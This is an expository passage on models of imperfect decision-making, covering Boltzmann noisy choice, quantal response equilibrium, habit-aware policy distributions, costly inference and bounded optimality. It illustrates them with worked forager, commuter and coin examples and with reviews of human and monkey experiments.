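The Boltzmann rule makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, so raising the stakes makes every mistake rarer relative to the best choice. The table shows what happens to the noisy forager (β = 1) when an experimenter multiplies both the food and the penalty for waiting by 2 or 10.

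| Wait (minutes) | Loss at the original stakes | Original stakes | Stakes × 2 | Stakes × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 6% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 25% | 27% | 7% |
| 3 | 0 | 32% | 44% | 90% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 22% | 21% | 2% |
| 5 | 1.06 | 11% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 6 | 1.91 | 5% | 1% | under 0.1% |

The forager with the false belief would open its box after one minute at any of these stakes, because multiplying every payoff by the same number does not change which wait looks best. Raising the stakes is therefore a natural way to distinguish between the two theories.

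The prediction assumes that β stays the same when the stakes change. Researchers cannot test this with data from a single level of stakes, because they can estimate only β multiplied by the scale of the rewards, as Pitis points out. They often fix one of the two by convention. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) sets the temperature to 1 and measures rewards in the resulting units. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) instead measures utility in units of a fixed number of game tokens, so that a given β means the same thing in every game.

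Noise also does less harm than a wrong model in long tasks, at least in the worst case. A Boltzmann agent with |A| actions loses at most ln|A|/β per decision on average, and Pitis gives a limit of ln|A|/(β(1−γ)) for a whole task. Making the effective horizon ten times longer raises this limit tenfold, but it raises the simulation lemma's bound for transition errors a hundredfold, because that bound grows with the square of the horizon.

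### Quantal response equilibrium

In a game, the value of an action depends on what the other players do, and they make errors too. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) extends noisy choice to games. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, each player more often takes the actions with higher expected payoffs, given the errors the other players make.

Suppose Ann and Ben each show one side of a coin. Ann wins 4 if both show heads and 1 if both show tails, and Ben wins 1 if the coins differ. In a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, Ann shows heads half the time and Ben a fifth of the time. The 4 makes Ben avoid heads, but it has no effect on Ann, who would show heads equally often if the prize were 40. With p for Ann's probability of heads and q for Ben's, the quantal response equilibrium under the Boltzmann rule solves

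$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(5q-1)}}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(1-2p)}}.$$

At β = 1, Ann shows heads 72% of the time and Ben 39%. At β = 5, the figures are 63% and 22%, and they approach the Nash values as β grows. At any finite β above zero, the large prize makes Ann favour heads, as one might expect of a real player.

McKelvey and Palfrey proved that an equilibrium of this kind always exists. They also showed that as the errors shrink, the Boltzmann version approaches Nash equilibria and, in almost every game, picks out a single one. They fitted the model to data from several experiments. The tutorial *Doing statistical game theory* reworks their examples, including one from Ochs's experiment on a game much like Ann and Ben's. McKelvey and Palfrey later extended the theory to games in which players move in turn.

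Players in this equilibrium have no false beliefs. Ann knows exactly how often Ben errs, and Ben knows exactly how often Ann does. In the theory, all errors come from the act of choosing, even where a mistaken belief about one's opponent would be an obvious alternative explanation.

### Inferring goals from noisy behaviour

A model with noise is most useful to an observer who does not know what someone wants. Suppose a person in a corridor is heading for a door at one end or the other, and each step costs 1. Stepping away from their door makes the walk two steps longer than stepping towards it, so at β = 1 the person steps towards it e², or about 7.4, times as often as away from it. If they take five steps left and one step right, the evidence favours the left door by e⁸, or about 3,000 to 1. An observer who assumed the person optimised perfectly would have to rule out both doors.

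Errors also show how strongly someone prefers one thing to another. A driver who always takes a 20-minute road over a 30-minute one reveals only that they prefer the shorter road. If the driver instead takes it 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1, so saving ten minutes is worth ln 4, about 1.39, in units of 1/β. If a £2 toll on the shorter road leads the driver to choose each road half the time, saving ten minutes is worth £2 to them, whatever β is.

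*Maximum-entropy reward inference* applies this reasoning to whole sequences of actions. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit the method to Ziebart and colleagues (2008). The researcher describes each route by a list of features f, such as minutes and tolls, and calculates the driver's average for each feature. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce those averages. The method selects the one with the highest *entropy*, meaning the most spread out, so as to assume as little as possible beyond the data. When actions have certain effects, the solution is

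$$P(\text{route}) \propto e^{\,w\cdot f(\text{route})},$$

where the weights w give the reward for each feature. This is the Boltzmann rule applied to routes, with β absorbed into the weights. For a single decision, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* notes, the method reduces to McFadden's model.

None of this requires the researcher to know why the driver errs. A fitted β can describe errors caused by distraction, haste or poor arithmetic, and *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model* (2026) uses it as a single score for how consistently a person decides. The rule also applies in new surroundings without new data on people, provided the observer knows the rewards there. A model that learns by imitating recorded behaviour often cannot be reused this way.

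### Duplicate options

The best-known objection to the rule concerns options that are nearly the same. *Conditional Logit Models* (2023), a set of University of Chicago notes, attributes the usual example to McFadden. A commuter likes cars and buses equally and chooses each half the time. The bus company then paints half its buses red and the other half blue. If the two colours are treated as separate options, the rule gives each of the three equally good options a third. The car's share falls from 50% to 33%, when a sensible forecast would be 50% for the car and 25% for each colour of bus.

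In Pitis's version, a language model must choose among 11 equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The rule gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91% and the other reply 9%. In long tasks, the distortion can spread to earlier decisions. The maximum-entropy version of the rule values a state at (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ), so adding a second bus that differs only in colour raises the value of being at the bus stop by ln 2/β. Pitis interprets this increase as the value of being able to choose, but this commuter gains nothing from choosing between two paint colours.

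The reply is to group similar options. In McFadden's *nested logit* model, the commuter first chooses between car and bus, with inverse temperature μ, and then between bus colours, with inverse temperature β. With two identical buses, the odds of bus over car are 2^(μ/β) to 1. If μ equals β, the buses get two thirds of the trips, as before. If μ is a fifth of β, they get 53%, and their share approaches one half as the ratio shrinks towards zero. This corrects the predicted shares, but someone has to decide which options belong together, and the model has more than one parameter to fit.

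### Noise that can fit anything

A theorist who may choose any kind of noise can explain any behaviour. Suppose option A is worth 1 more than option B, yet a person picks B 90% of the time. Let B's disturbance be +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. It averages zero, like ordinary noise, and produces exactly the observed choices. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved more generally that even under strong restrictions on the disturbances, quantal response equilibrium can match any distribution of behaviour in any simultaneous-move game. A good fit is therefore no evidence for the theory unless the researcher has restricted the noise further.

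*Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games*, a chapter from a book by Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, answers by restricting the choice probabilities directly. In a "regular" model, every action has some chance of being chosen, the probabilities change smoothly with the payoffs, raising an action's payoff makes it more likely, and better actions are more likely than worse ones. The person who usually picks B, the worse action, breaks the last condition.

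These conditions rule out most behaviour in Ann and Ben's game without any assumption about the formula. If Ann showed heads less than half the time, Ben would do better with heads and would show it more than half the time. But heads would then be Ann's better choice too, so she would show it more than half the time, which contradicts the assumption. So Ann must show heads more than half the time, and Ben between 20% and 50% of the time. Those ranges cover 15% of all possible pairs of probabilities, and data in the other 85% would refute the theory.

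The restrictions also mean that regular noise cannot explain every kind of error. The mistaken forager always chooses the second-worst of its six waits, which no regular model allows. The reply to Haile and colleagues makes noisy choice testable by ruling out some behaviour, so the theory does not fit every agent.

### Habits

The ordinary Boltzmann rule treats each error as a fresh accident. If someone walks to work by a slow route on Monday, the rule gives the same chance of the slow route on Tuesday as it did before, even though people tend to repeat themselves. Laidlaw and Dragan's remedy, in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, is to apply the rule to whole policies instead of separate actions or routes:

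$$P(\pi) \propto e^{\beta V_\varphi(\pi)}.$$

In effect, a person draws a policy once and then keeps it. Better policies are more likely to be drawn, and an observer can update the probabilities by Bayes' rule after seeing the person act.

Suppose there are three routes, A, B and C, and each person takes their usual route 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Route B is the shortest, so it is the usual route for 85% of people, while A is the usual route for 10% and C for 5%. Before seeing a stranger travel, an observer gives them a 13.5% chance of taking A. After seeing them take A for one day, the observer raises the chance for the next day to 62%, and after four days on A, to 90%. Under a model with independent errors, the chance would stay at 13.5%.

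A realistic task has far too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore train a neural network that takes the current state and a list of 1,000 random numbers, and outputs the probability of each action. Each list turns the network into a different policy. Training favours policies that earn high rewards. To keep the policies varied, a second network learns to tell them apart from a reference population, in which each policy prefers a randomly chosen action in each state and takes it fairly consistently. The first network is penalised when its policies are easy to tell apart from that population. To predict a person's next action, Laidlaw and Dragan draw 50,000 policies, simulate a game with each, and train a third network to predict the next action from everything that has happened so far in the game, using no human data to train any of the three networks.

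The first test of the method used simulated people who walked back and forth around an obstacle. Each had a usual side and took it between 50% and 100% of the time. The policy distribution predicted their movements better than the ordinary rule at every level of consistency, including 50%, because the simulated people never turned back halfway and the ordinary rule still gave some probability to their doing so.

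The more important test used recordings of real pairs playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. Each game lasted about 1,200 time steps, or three minutes. In all three kitchens tested, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted the players no better than random guessing. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate other human players.

Much of the ordinary model's failure came from moments when players did nothing. Standing still made up most of the recorded actions, so a model could score well just by predicting it. Policies drawn without regard to reward seemed to predict about as well as the policy distribution until Laidlaw and Dragan removed these actions. The ordinary model then improved but still came last of the three main models, and the policy distribution picked the right action slightly less often than the imitation model.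 Knowing the players' goal and allowing for habits therefore both help prediction, but the gap between the models is smaller than the main comparison suggests.

Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial cooks to work with people and tested them on a simulated human partner. In all three kitchens, cooks trained with the policy distribution did better than cooks trained with the ordinary rule. Giving the cooks a memory of their partner's earlier actions made little difference, which is odd if adapting to habits is the method's main strength. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that policies with memory were harder to train.

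The policy distribution still gives a low prior probability to habits that cause large losses. The mistaken forager loses 1.75 per visit, or 17.5 in all when γ is 0.9. With β at 1, its policy is, before any observations, about 40 million times less likely than the best one. Laidlaw and Dragan acknowledge that the method may fail for people who are far from optimal. The method can detect a habit, but it doesn't give a reason for it, such as a belief that would predict when the person will drop it.

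Cundy and Filan explain habits by modelling people as choosing among familiar routines as well as single actions. A taxi driver might reach a landmark by way of their workplace because they know that route well. The Boltzmann rule governs the choice of routine, and once a routine starts, the driver follows it with little or no noise. Cundy and Filan tested the model on Wikispeedia, a game in which players click from one Wikipedia article to another in search of a target. The model had to distinguish the player's real target from another article equally far away. The ordinary Boltzmann rule identified the target correctly 62% of the time, and adding routines for reaching well-known pages raised this to 66%. The best fit had about 150 such pages.

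Later models add structure in similar ways. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) uses one β for how the person chooses a plan and another for how well they carry it out. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* adds a tendency to repeat the previous action. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) suggests mixing a fixed habit with Boltzmann choice and lets β depend on the situation.

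### Letting β vary

People choose more reliably in some situations than in others, so a single β may be too crude. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces it with a function β(s) of the state. With c(s) for the cost of passing through state s, the probability of a route becomes

$$P(\text{route}) \propto \exp\Bigl(-\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{route}} \beta(s)\,c(s)\Bigr).$$

This formula adds noise in difficult places, but it also produces a systematic error, because a low β(s) makes the person neglect the costs of that state. If one route costs 3 and passes through a state where β is 1, and another costs 5 and passes through a state where β is 0.2, the exponents are −3 and −1, so the person takes the higher-cost route about seven times as often. β(s) is also hard to distinguish from the cost itself, since only their product affects behaviour. Lerner proposes studying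 several people who share a goal but differ in skill. The evidence so far is thin, since Lerner recovered the parameters of simulated agents in a small grid world but did not carry out the planned experiments on human data.

People who are still learning pose a different problem, because their errors change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the Boltzmann rule does not model learning. The paper therefore applies the rule to the learner's current estimate of the rewards, and assumes that this estimate approaches the truth. In this model, the learner's errors come from both noise in its choices and mistakes in its estimate.

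Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary β from one judgement to the next. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a *reward model* learns to score answers accordingly. A fixed β cannot correct a common bias. If people prefer the biased answer three times out of four, the model concludes that it is better by ln 3/β, and changing β only rescales the gap. Horter and colleagues ask a language model to estimate the probability D that a given preference reflects a cognitive bias, and then set

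$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}},$$

where the threshold θ and the steepness k are constants that they tune. A suspicious preference gets a β near zero and barely affects the reward model, so a minority of sound judgements can outweigh a biased majority.

In their main test, simulated annotators chose the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained on these choices with a fixed β gave the correct answer about 1.7% of the time. With the variable β it gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. The improvement depended on whether the judge could recognise the bias. The gain over a fixed β exceeded 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias where the judge was more than 85% accurate, but was at most one point for the four types where it was less than 55% accurate. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias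 to reverse the judge's verdicts where it was consistently wrong. A variable β can thus cope with systematic error, but only if the observer knows which bias is at work, and one of the main attractions of the Boltzmann rule is that the observer doesn't need to know this.

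## The case for limited computation and rules of thumb

The theories of wrong models and noisy choice describe an agent's fault but don't explain it. One possible explanation is that calculation takes time and energy. Ortega and Braun (2012) point out in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* that a predator would catch an antelope that stopped to compare every escape route. A *computation-limited agent* does as well as it can, given the time and energy that thinking takes. If people and animals are agents of this kind, their false beliefs and random errors may both result from limited computation.

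### From satisficing to the best program

Herbert Simon objected that economists' models ignored limits on time and deliberation. In his best-known alternative, *satisficing*, a person considers options until one meets a preset standard, the aspiration level, and then stops looking. Suppose the one-box forager of the earlier example knows that food arrives with probability 0.5 per minute, and considers a wait of one minute, then two, and so on. If its aspiration level is 5, it chooses to wait two minutes, which is worth 5.50, after evaluating two options instead of six. If its aspiration level is 4, it opens the box after one minute, as the mistaken forager does, but without any false belief.

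Satisficing is only one way to save effort, and a different design might do better. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) ask what the best design would be. They reject two obvious answers. The first is a chess program that is sure to find the best move eventually, which is useless if it takes 10^50 times too long. The second is a program that first works out how long to think about each move. That calculation also takes time and is often harder than choosing the move.

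Their own answer, *bounded optimality*, applies to whole programs instead of single decisions. For a machine M in an environment E, the bounded-optimal program is

$$l^* = \arg\max_{l\,\in\,\mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, E),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that the machine can run and V is the value it earns in that environment when it runs program l. A designer, or evolution, can do the searching in advance, so the agent never has to work out how much to think.

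Russell and Subramanian illustrate the idea with an automated mail sorter. Suppose a letter arrives every second and the sorter has two programs for reading addresses. The careful one reads 99% of addresses correctly but takes two seconds, and the hasty one reads 90% correctly in half a second. The careful program can handle only half the letters, so it sorts 49.5% of the mail correctly and the hasty program is better. On a machine four times as fast, the careful program keeps up and is the better choice. If the hasty program makes its errors by confusing handwritten 1s and 7s, the errors are systematic, and an observer could describe the machine as having a false belief about what a 7 looks like. The hasty program would still be the better choice for the slower machine, despite that false belief.

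Limits on computation can even improve the outcome. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If players with unlimited computation play a known number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for both to defect throughout. Russell and Subramanian cite Neyman's theorem that a mostly cooperative equilibrium exists when each player is a simple machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. For instance, a machine with fewer states than rounds cannot count to the last round, so it cannot wait until then to defect.

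### Why costly thinking leads to Boltzmann choice

Finding a bounded-optimal program requires a full description of the machine, which nobody has for a brain. Ortega and Braun use a general measure of effort instead. Their agent starts with default probabilities p₀(a), which describe what it would do without thinking, and uses effort to change these into new probabilities q(a). They assume that the effort of settling on an outcome depends only on its probability, that less probable outcomes take more effort, and that narrowing the options in two stages takes the same total effort as doing so in one. Probabilities multiply from stage to stage while the effort adds up, so settling on an outcome with probability p must take effort −ln p/β for some number β. Settling on one of two equally likely options takes 0.69/β, and one of six takes 1.79/β.

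With U(a) for the value of an action, the agent then maximises

$$\sum_a q(a)\,U(a) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a q(a)\ln\frac{q(a)}{p_0(a)}.$$

The first sum is the expected reward and the second term is the cost of departing from habit. Let

$$p(a) = \frac{p_0(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b p_0(b)\,e^{\beta U(b)}.$$

Substituting U(a) = (1/β) ln(Z p(a)/p₀(a)) turns the whole objective into

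$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a q(a)\ln\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}.$$

The remaining sum is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. So the agent does best by choosing with probabilities p, which is the Boltzmann rule weighted by habit. If p₀ is the same for every action, the agent has no habits and this is the ordinary Boltzmann rule. The earlier theory left the inverse temperature β unexplained, but here 1/β is the utility the agent loses per unit of thinking. The agent optimises perfectly in the limit where 1/β is zero, and its choices approach its habits as 1/β grows.

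For the one-box forager with β = 1 and no habits, the sums come out as follows.

| How the forager chooses | Average reward | Cost of thinking | Reward minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.86 | 0 | 4.86 |
| By the Boltzmann rule | 5.30 | 0.20 | 5.10 |
| Always the best wait | 5.75 | 1.79 | 3.96 |

At this price, always finding the best wait is worse than not thinking at all. The noisy forager's errors are a sensible economy.

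Adding habits lets the same theory explain systematic error. Suppose the forager used to live where food came quickly. By habit it opens the box after one minute on 90% of visits and chooses each of the other waits 2% of the time. It knows that food now arrives with probability 0.5, but with β at 1 it still opens the box after one minute 73% of the time. Its average reward is 4.38, which is less than random choice earns and so lower than the ordinary Boltzmann rule allows. An observer could easily mistake it for the forager with the false belief. But if an experimenter multiplies every payoff by five, thinking becomes worth the effort and it opens the box after one minute less than 1% of the time, while the forager with the false belief would behave as before.

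The resulting rule depends on the assumed measure of effort. An agent could not save effort by doing this calculation, because the formula requires the value of every option. The formula describes what a well-designed program would achieve but does not specify the program.

### Why costly inference leads to biased beliefs

Holding a belief may be costly too. Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and colleagues (2021), in *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference*, suppose that the brain needs more resources, such as neurons or electrical spikes, to represent a precise belief than a vague one. Let P be the belief that Bayes' rule recommends after an observation. The agent adopts the belief P̂ that minimises

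$$\sum \hat P \ln\frac{\hat P}{P} \;+\; \lambda \sum \hat P \ln \hat P.$$

The first sum measures how far the agent's belief departs from the recommended one. The second measures its precision, and λ is the price of precision. Collecting terms gives

$$(1+\lambda)\sum \hat P \ln\frac{\hat P}{P^{1/(1+\lambda)}},$$

and by the same argument as for choice, this is smallest when P̂ is proportional to P raised to the power 1/(1+λ). By Bayes' rule, P is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, so the cost raises both to that power. When λ is 1, the power is one half. If the prior and the evidence together justify odds of 9 to 1, the agent ends up with odds of 3 to 1, and its confidence falls from 90% to 75%.

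The flattening happens again after every observation, so old evidence fades. With λ at 0.1, the latest observation counts as 0.91 of an observation, the one before it as 0.83, and so on. These weights never add up to more than 1/λ, so the agent never has more than ten observations' worth of evidence, however long it watches. If it watches a coin and starts with no idea how biased the coin is, its estimate of the chance of heads averages

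$$\frac{p+\lambda}{1+2\lambda},$$

where p is the true chance. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the average estimate is 83%. It also keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. A single cost therefore produces an error in a constant direction and another that varies over time. The second looks like noise to anyone who ignores the order of the flips, but an observer who tracked the recent flips could predict it.

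A false belief can produce almost the same behaviour. An agent that thinks someone may swap the coin at any moment also has reason to discount old flips. *Human Inferences about Sequences* (Meyniel, Maheu and Dehaene, 2016) models people as assuming that the probabilities behind a sequence have a fixed chance of changing suddenly before each observation. If that chance is 9%, a flip from k steps earlier has a probability of 0.91^k of still being relevant. The learner with λ at 0.1 discounts old flips at the same rate. The match is not exact, because an agent that believes in change discounts the past more heavily when recent events suggest a change, while the learner with λ at 0.1 always forgets at the same rate.

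Forgetting may even result from both a model in which the world changes and limited computation. *Encoding surprise by retinal ganglion cells* considers a nerve cell that has to track a changing world. Exact inference would require numerical integration, which a single cell may be unable to perform. Steady forgetting would approximate that inference using only simple updates.

### An experiment with lightning

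Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and Azeredo da Silveira (2024), in *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction*, tested the idea that inference uses limited mental resources in an experiment with about twenty people. Participants predicted which of two rods lightning would strike next in a series of imaginary towns. In each town they watched 200 strikes and then made 200 predictions. The strikes were independent and the probabilities never changed within a town, so the best strategy was always to choose the likelier rod. Instead, at every probability tested, from 5% to 95%, people were more likely to choose a rod if it had just been struck.

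Earlier strikes had a subtler effect. People who had just seen strikes on rods A, B and A, in that order, were less likely to predict A next than people who had seen B, B, A, although the first sequence contains more As. The difference was statistically significant at 8 of the 19 probabilities. A learner who keeps a fading count of which rod follows which would behave like this, because A, B, A includes a case of A followed by B. Only models that combined such counts with a penalty on precision reproduced the pattern.

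These learners allow for the possibility that each strike depends on the last. The strikes are in fact independent, but the learners' model is not misspecified, because it includes that case. Without the cost, they would eventually learn that the strikes are independent. According to Prat-Carrabin and colleagues, the cost stops them from learning this.

The experiment is good evidence that people keep fading counts, but it does not show why, because people who believe the world changes, as in Meyniel, Maheu and Dehaene's model, would keep much the same counts. Prat-Carrabin and colleagues reply that a belief in change does not explain why people fail to learn that a stable world is stable. That is a fair objection, but an explanation based on a computational burden that nobody has measured directly is also incomplete.

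### Simplified models and faulty memories

A person can also save effort before calculating anything, by leaving details out of the model. Suppose a cyclist's route has two level crossings, and a closed one delays her by ten minutes. It takes her half a minute to find out whether a crossing is closed and to plan around it. The first closes on 20% of mornings, so ignoring it would delay her by two minutes on average. The second closes on 1% of mornings, so ignoring it would delay her by only six seconds on average. She should check the first and plan as though the second were always open.

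More generally, if m is a simplified model, π_m the best policy according to m, and C(m) the effort of planning with it, the agent wants the m that maximises

$$V_\varphi(\pi_m) - C(m).$$

This agent optimises under a wrong model that is worth having. It differs from someone who is misinformed, because the cyclist would say, if asked, that the second crossing sometimes closes. If a delay would make her miss a flight, and she would give up 600 minutes to avoid that, ignoring the chance of a closure would lose her the equivalent of six minutes on average. She would therefore check the crossing, whereas someone who believed that it never closed would not.

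Working out exactly which details are safe to ignore may take longer than planning with all of them, which is the same regress that Russell and Subramanian found in chess programs. A cyclist who makes many similar journeys can avoid this by learning which details usually matter.

Poor memory leads to inaccurate beliefs more directly. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) simulated agents in a T-shaped maze. Each agent starts in a corridor and can look into a room at the bottom, where it sees an object such as a ball. It then has to walk to the arm of the T that contains the same object. At every step, it forgets each of its memories of the object with probability θ. The agent forms its belief as if it had seen only what it still remembers, then acts well on that belief. Kwon and colleagues' agents have wrong models but perfect memories.

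An agent with perfect memory looked once and went straight to the right arm. At θ = 0.4, the agent stayed to look several times. This helped because one memory has only a 22% chance of lasting three steps, while five such memories give a 70% chance that at least one survives. At θ = 0.7, the agent forgot on the way and went back to check. At θ = 1, it guessed without looking. Each agent had practised with its own memory, so these strategies allow for forgetting.

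Zhu and colleagues also inferred an agent's memory from its movements. After 45 steps the error in the estimate of θ had fallen by 90%, although the method sometimes could not distinguish values such as 0.4 and 0.6, which lead to similar actions. They then trained an artificial assistant to help the agents. It mostly left those with good memories alone, gave reminders to moderately forgetful ones, and told the most forgetful where to go, because they would have forgotten a reminder at once. These were all simulations, and the inference program was given the rules of the maze and the kind of forgetting to look for. The results therefore show that memory limits can leave a recognisable trace in behaviour, but not that they cause human errors.

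### Rules of thumb and matching

People and animals may not optimise anything, even if we count the effort of thinking. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that limited minds rely on quick rules of thumb that use little information. One of the simplest is *win-stay, lose-switch*, which means repeating a choice that was rewarded and abandoning one that was not. An animal can follow this rule without any beliefs about how the world produces rewards.

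However, such rules can produce the same overall behaviour as sophisticated planning. Animals often divide their choices in proportion to the rewards they get from each option, which is called *matching*. Shahidi and colleagues simulated two agents in their foraging task, in which rewards became available at random times at two boxes and stayed there until collected. One agent had no information about timing or reward rates, and switched boxes when its count of unrewarded presses passed a randomly varying limit. The other was given the exact chance of a reward at each box at every moment, and switched when the difference justified the walk. Both came close to matching, so one cannot tell from matching alone which strategy an animal is using.

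When a press brought no reward, the monkeys waited longer before the next one, by 10% if they had waited a short time before the failed press and by 42% if they had waited a long time. They were also more likely to switch boxes if the failed press followed a long wait. Under a rule that only counts failures, the length of the earlier wait would make no difference. The monkeys seem to have known that waiting improves the odds of a reward, which suggests they used some model of the task rather than the simplest rule of thumb.

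In Shahidi and colleagues' task, a neglected box fills up, so it makes sense to return to the poorer box now and then. Kubanek and Snyder (2015), in *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands on Neural Computation*, used a task without that incentive. Two monkeys chose between a richer and a poorer target, whose average fluid rewards were in a ratio of 3 to 1 or 1.5 to 1. The amounts varied from trial to trial, and the richer target changed without warning every 7 to 17 trials. Exact matching would mean choosing the richer target 75% of the time at the first ratio and 60% at the second. The monkeys chose it about 73% and 61% of the time.

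The monkeys would have earned more by favouring the richer target more strongly. They scored 59.4% on a scale where random choice scores 50% and an agent that always knows the richer target scores 100%. Kubanek and Snyder fitted a model that estimates each target's value from the last three rewards and then chooses with a Boltzmann rule. When they tuned it to earn as much as possible, it scored 68.6% using only information that the monkeys also had. The monkeys got only about 5% less fluid than the tuned model. The scores make this difference look larger because even random choice earns three quarters of the maximum.

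Most of the shortfall came from β, which was 0.023 for the monkeys and 0.207 for the tuned model, meaning that the monkeys compared values too loosely. Kubanek and Snyder suggest that this was because neurons are noisy, and a brain can compare values more sharply only by averaging over more of them. In their simulation, the monkeys' β required at least 77 independent neurons and the tuned model's at least 6,651. They call this growth exponential, but their evidence is a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes, which indicates a power law. A ninefold increase in β takes about 86 times as many neurons, close to the square of nine. The requirement therefore grows much more slowly than an exponential, and several thousand neurons are not many for a monkey. The explanation works only if the true number is far higher, which Kubanek and Snyder think it is, partly because their simulation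 assumed that the noise in each neuron was independent.

Other explanations fit the same data. The monkeys may have been exploring, as Kubanek and Snyder acknowledge. The fitted model gave 82% of the weight to the most recent reward, so the monkeys' behaviour was also close to a noisy version of win-stay, lose-switch. Or they may have expected neglected targets to fill up, as food sources often do in nature, in which case matching would have been nearly rational under a wrong model. However, the monkeys gave the target they had not chosen a lower value than the tuned model did, which counts slightly against this last explanation, because an animal that expected the target to fill up should have given it a higher value.

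### Costs that can fit anything

A free choice of cost, like a free choice of noise, can explain any behaviour. In Ortega and Braun's formula, the default habits alone are enough. Whatever probabilities P(a) an experimenter observes, as long as none is zero, the habits

$$p_0(a) \propto P(a)\,e^{-\beta U(a)}$$

make the formula reproduce them exactly. The cost of inference is just as flexible. The 2021 paper by Prat-Carrabin and colleagues also considers an *unpredictability cost*, which assumes that the brain finds unpredictable surroundings harder to represent than predictable ones. Take a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and let λ be 0.5. A learner who pays for precision estimates the chance of heads at 60% on average, while one who pays for unpredictability settles on 81%. The literature contains biases in both directions. People overestimate small probabilities in some experiments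 and underestimate rare events in others, so a theorist could find a cost for each result.

One reply is that a cost should stay the same when conditions change. Once λ is known for one coin, the formula for the average estimate predicts the bias for every other coin. Prat-Carrabin and colleagues argue that a theory of false beliefs would also have to explain how the beliefs change from one condition to the next. In the lightning experiment, they estimated each person's cost separately for moderate and for extreme probabilities. The two estimates correlated at 0.75 for the precision cost and 0.47 for the unpredictability cost. This shows that the models capture something stable about each person, but it does not favour costs over beliefs, because a person's belief about how often the world changes could be equally stable.

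The theory's detailed predictions provide a stronger reply. An unpredictability-cost model gave the best overall fit for 60% of the participants, but no model of that kind can explain why people were less likely to predict A after A, B, A than after B, B, A. Even the participants whom those models fitted best showed this effect. The data therefore contradicted a cost that had seemed to fit, which could not happen if the theory were empty. Habits can be tested similarly if an experimenter measures them before changing the task, instead of inferring them afterwards from the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

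The most direct test would be to vary the reward for correct predictions. A higher reward should make people remember more of the past if they had been limiting the effort they put into remembering, but it gives people who believe the world changes no new reason to think it is stable. The lightning experiment did not vary the reward. A test that did would have to measure beliefs separately from choices, because higher pay also leads people to choose the likelier option more consistently, even if their beliefs stay the same.

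## Whether beliefs, goals and noise can be told apart

The main objection to the wrong-model theory is that it can explain any behaviour, given enough false beliefs to choose from. If an observer can also choose which goals to attribute to the agent, several combinations of beliefs and goals will usually explain the same behaviour. How much this matters depends on what else the observer knows and whether the agent's situation ever changes.

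### Three foragers that behave alike

Three of the foragers in the earlier examples open the box after one minute: the optimist (which believes p is 0.9), the pessimist (which believes p is 0.11) and the impatient one (which knows p is 0.5 but loses 3 per minute). They make identical choices however long an observer watches them.

Suppose the experimenter now raises the value of the food from 10 to 40.

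| Forager | Wait when the food is worth 10 | Wait when the food is worth 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Believes p = 0.9 | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| Believes p = 0.11 | 1 minute | 6 minutes (the longest allowed) |
| Knows p = 0.5, but a minute costs it 3 | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
| Optimal (p = 0.5, a minute costs 1) | 3 minutes | 5 minutes |

A single new condition separates them. With F for the value of the food and c for the cost of a minute, a forager that believes p adds an nth minute if

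$$F\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1} > c.$$

The optimist is nearly sure the food will have come within two minutes, so even valuable food gives it little reason to stay longer. The pessimist thinks every extra minute brings a fair chance of a large reward.

The new condition doesn't separate every belief from every goal, though. A forager that knows the true probability and loses 7 per minute also waits one minute and then two, like the optimist. The experimenter can tell them apart by raising the value of the food, F, in small steps. A forager adds its nth minute once F exceeds c/(p(1−p)^(n−1)), so each threshold is 1/(1−p) times the one before, whatever c is. The optimist starts to wait two minutes when the food is worth about 11 and three minutes when it is worth about 111, a ratio of 10. For the forager that loses 7 per minute, the thresholds are 28 and 56, a ratio of 2. The experimenter can work out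 a forager's belief from the ratio, then use that belief and the thresholds to work out its loss per minute.

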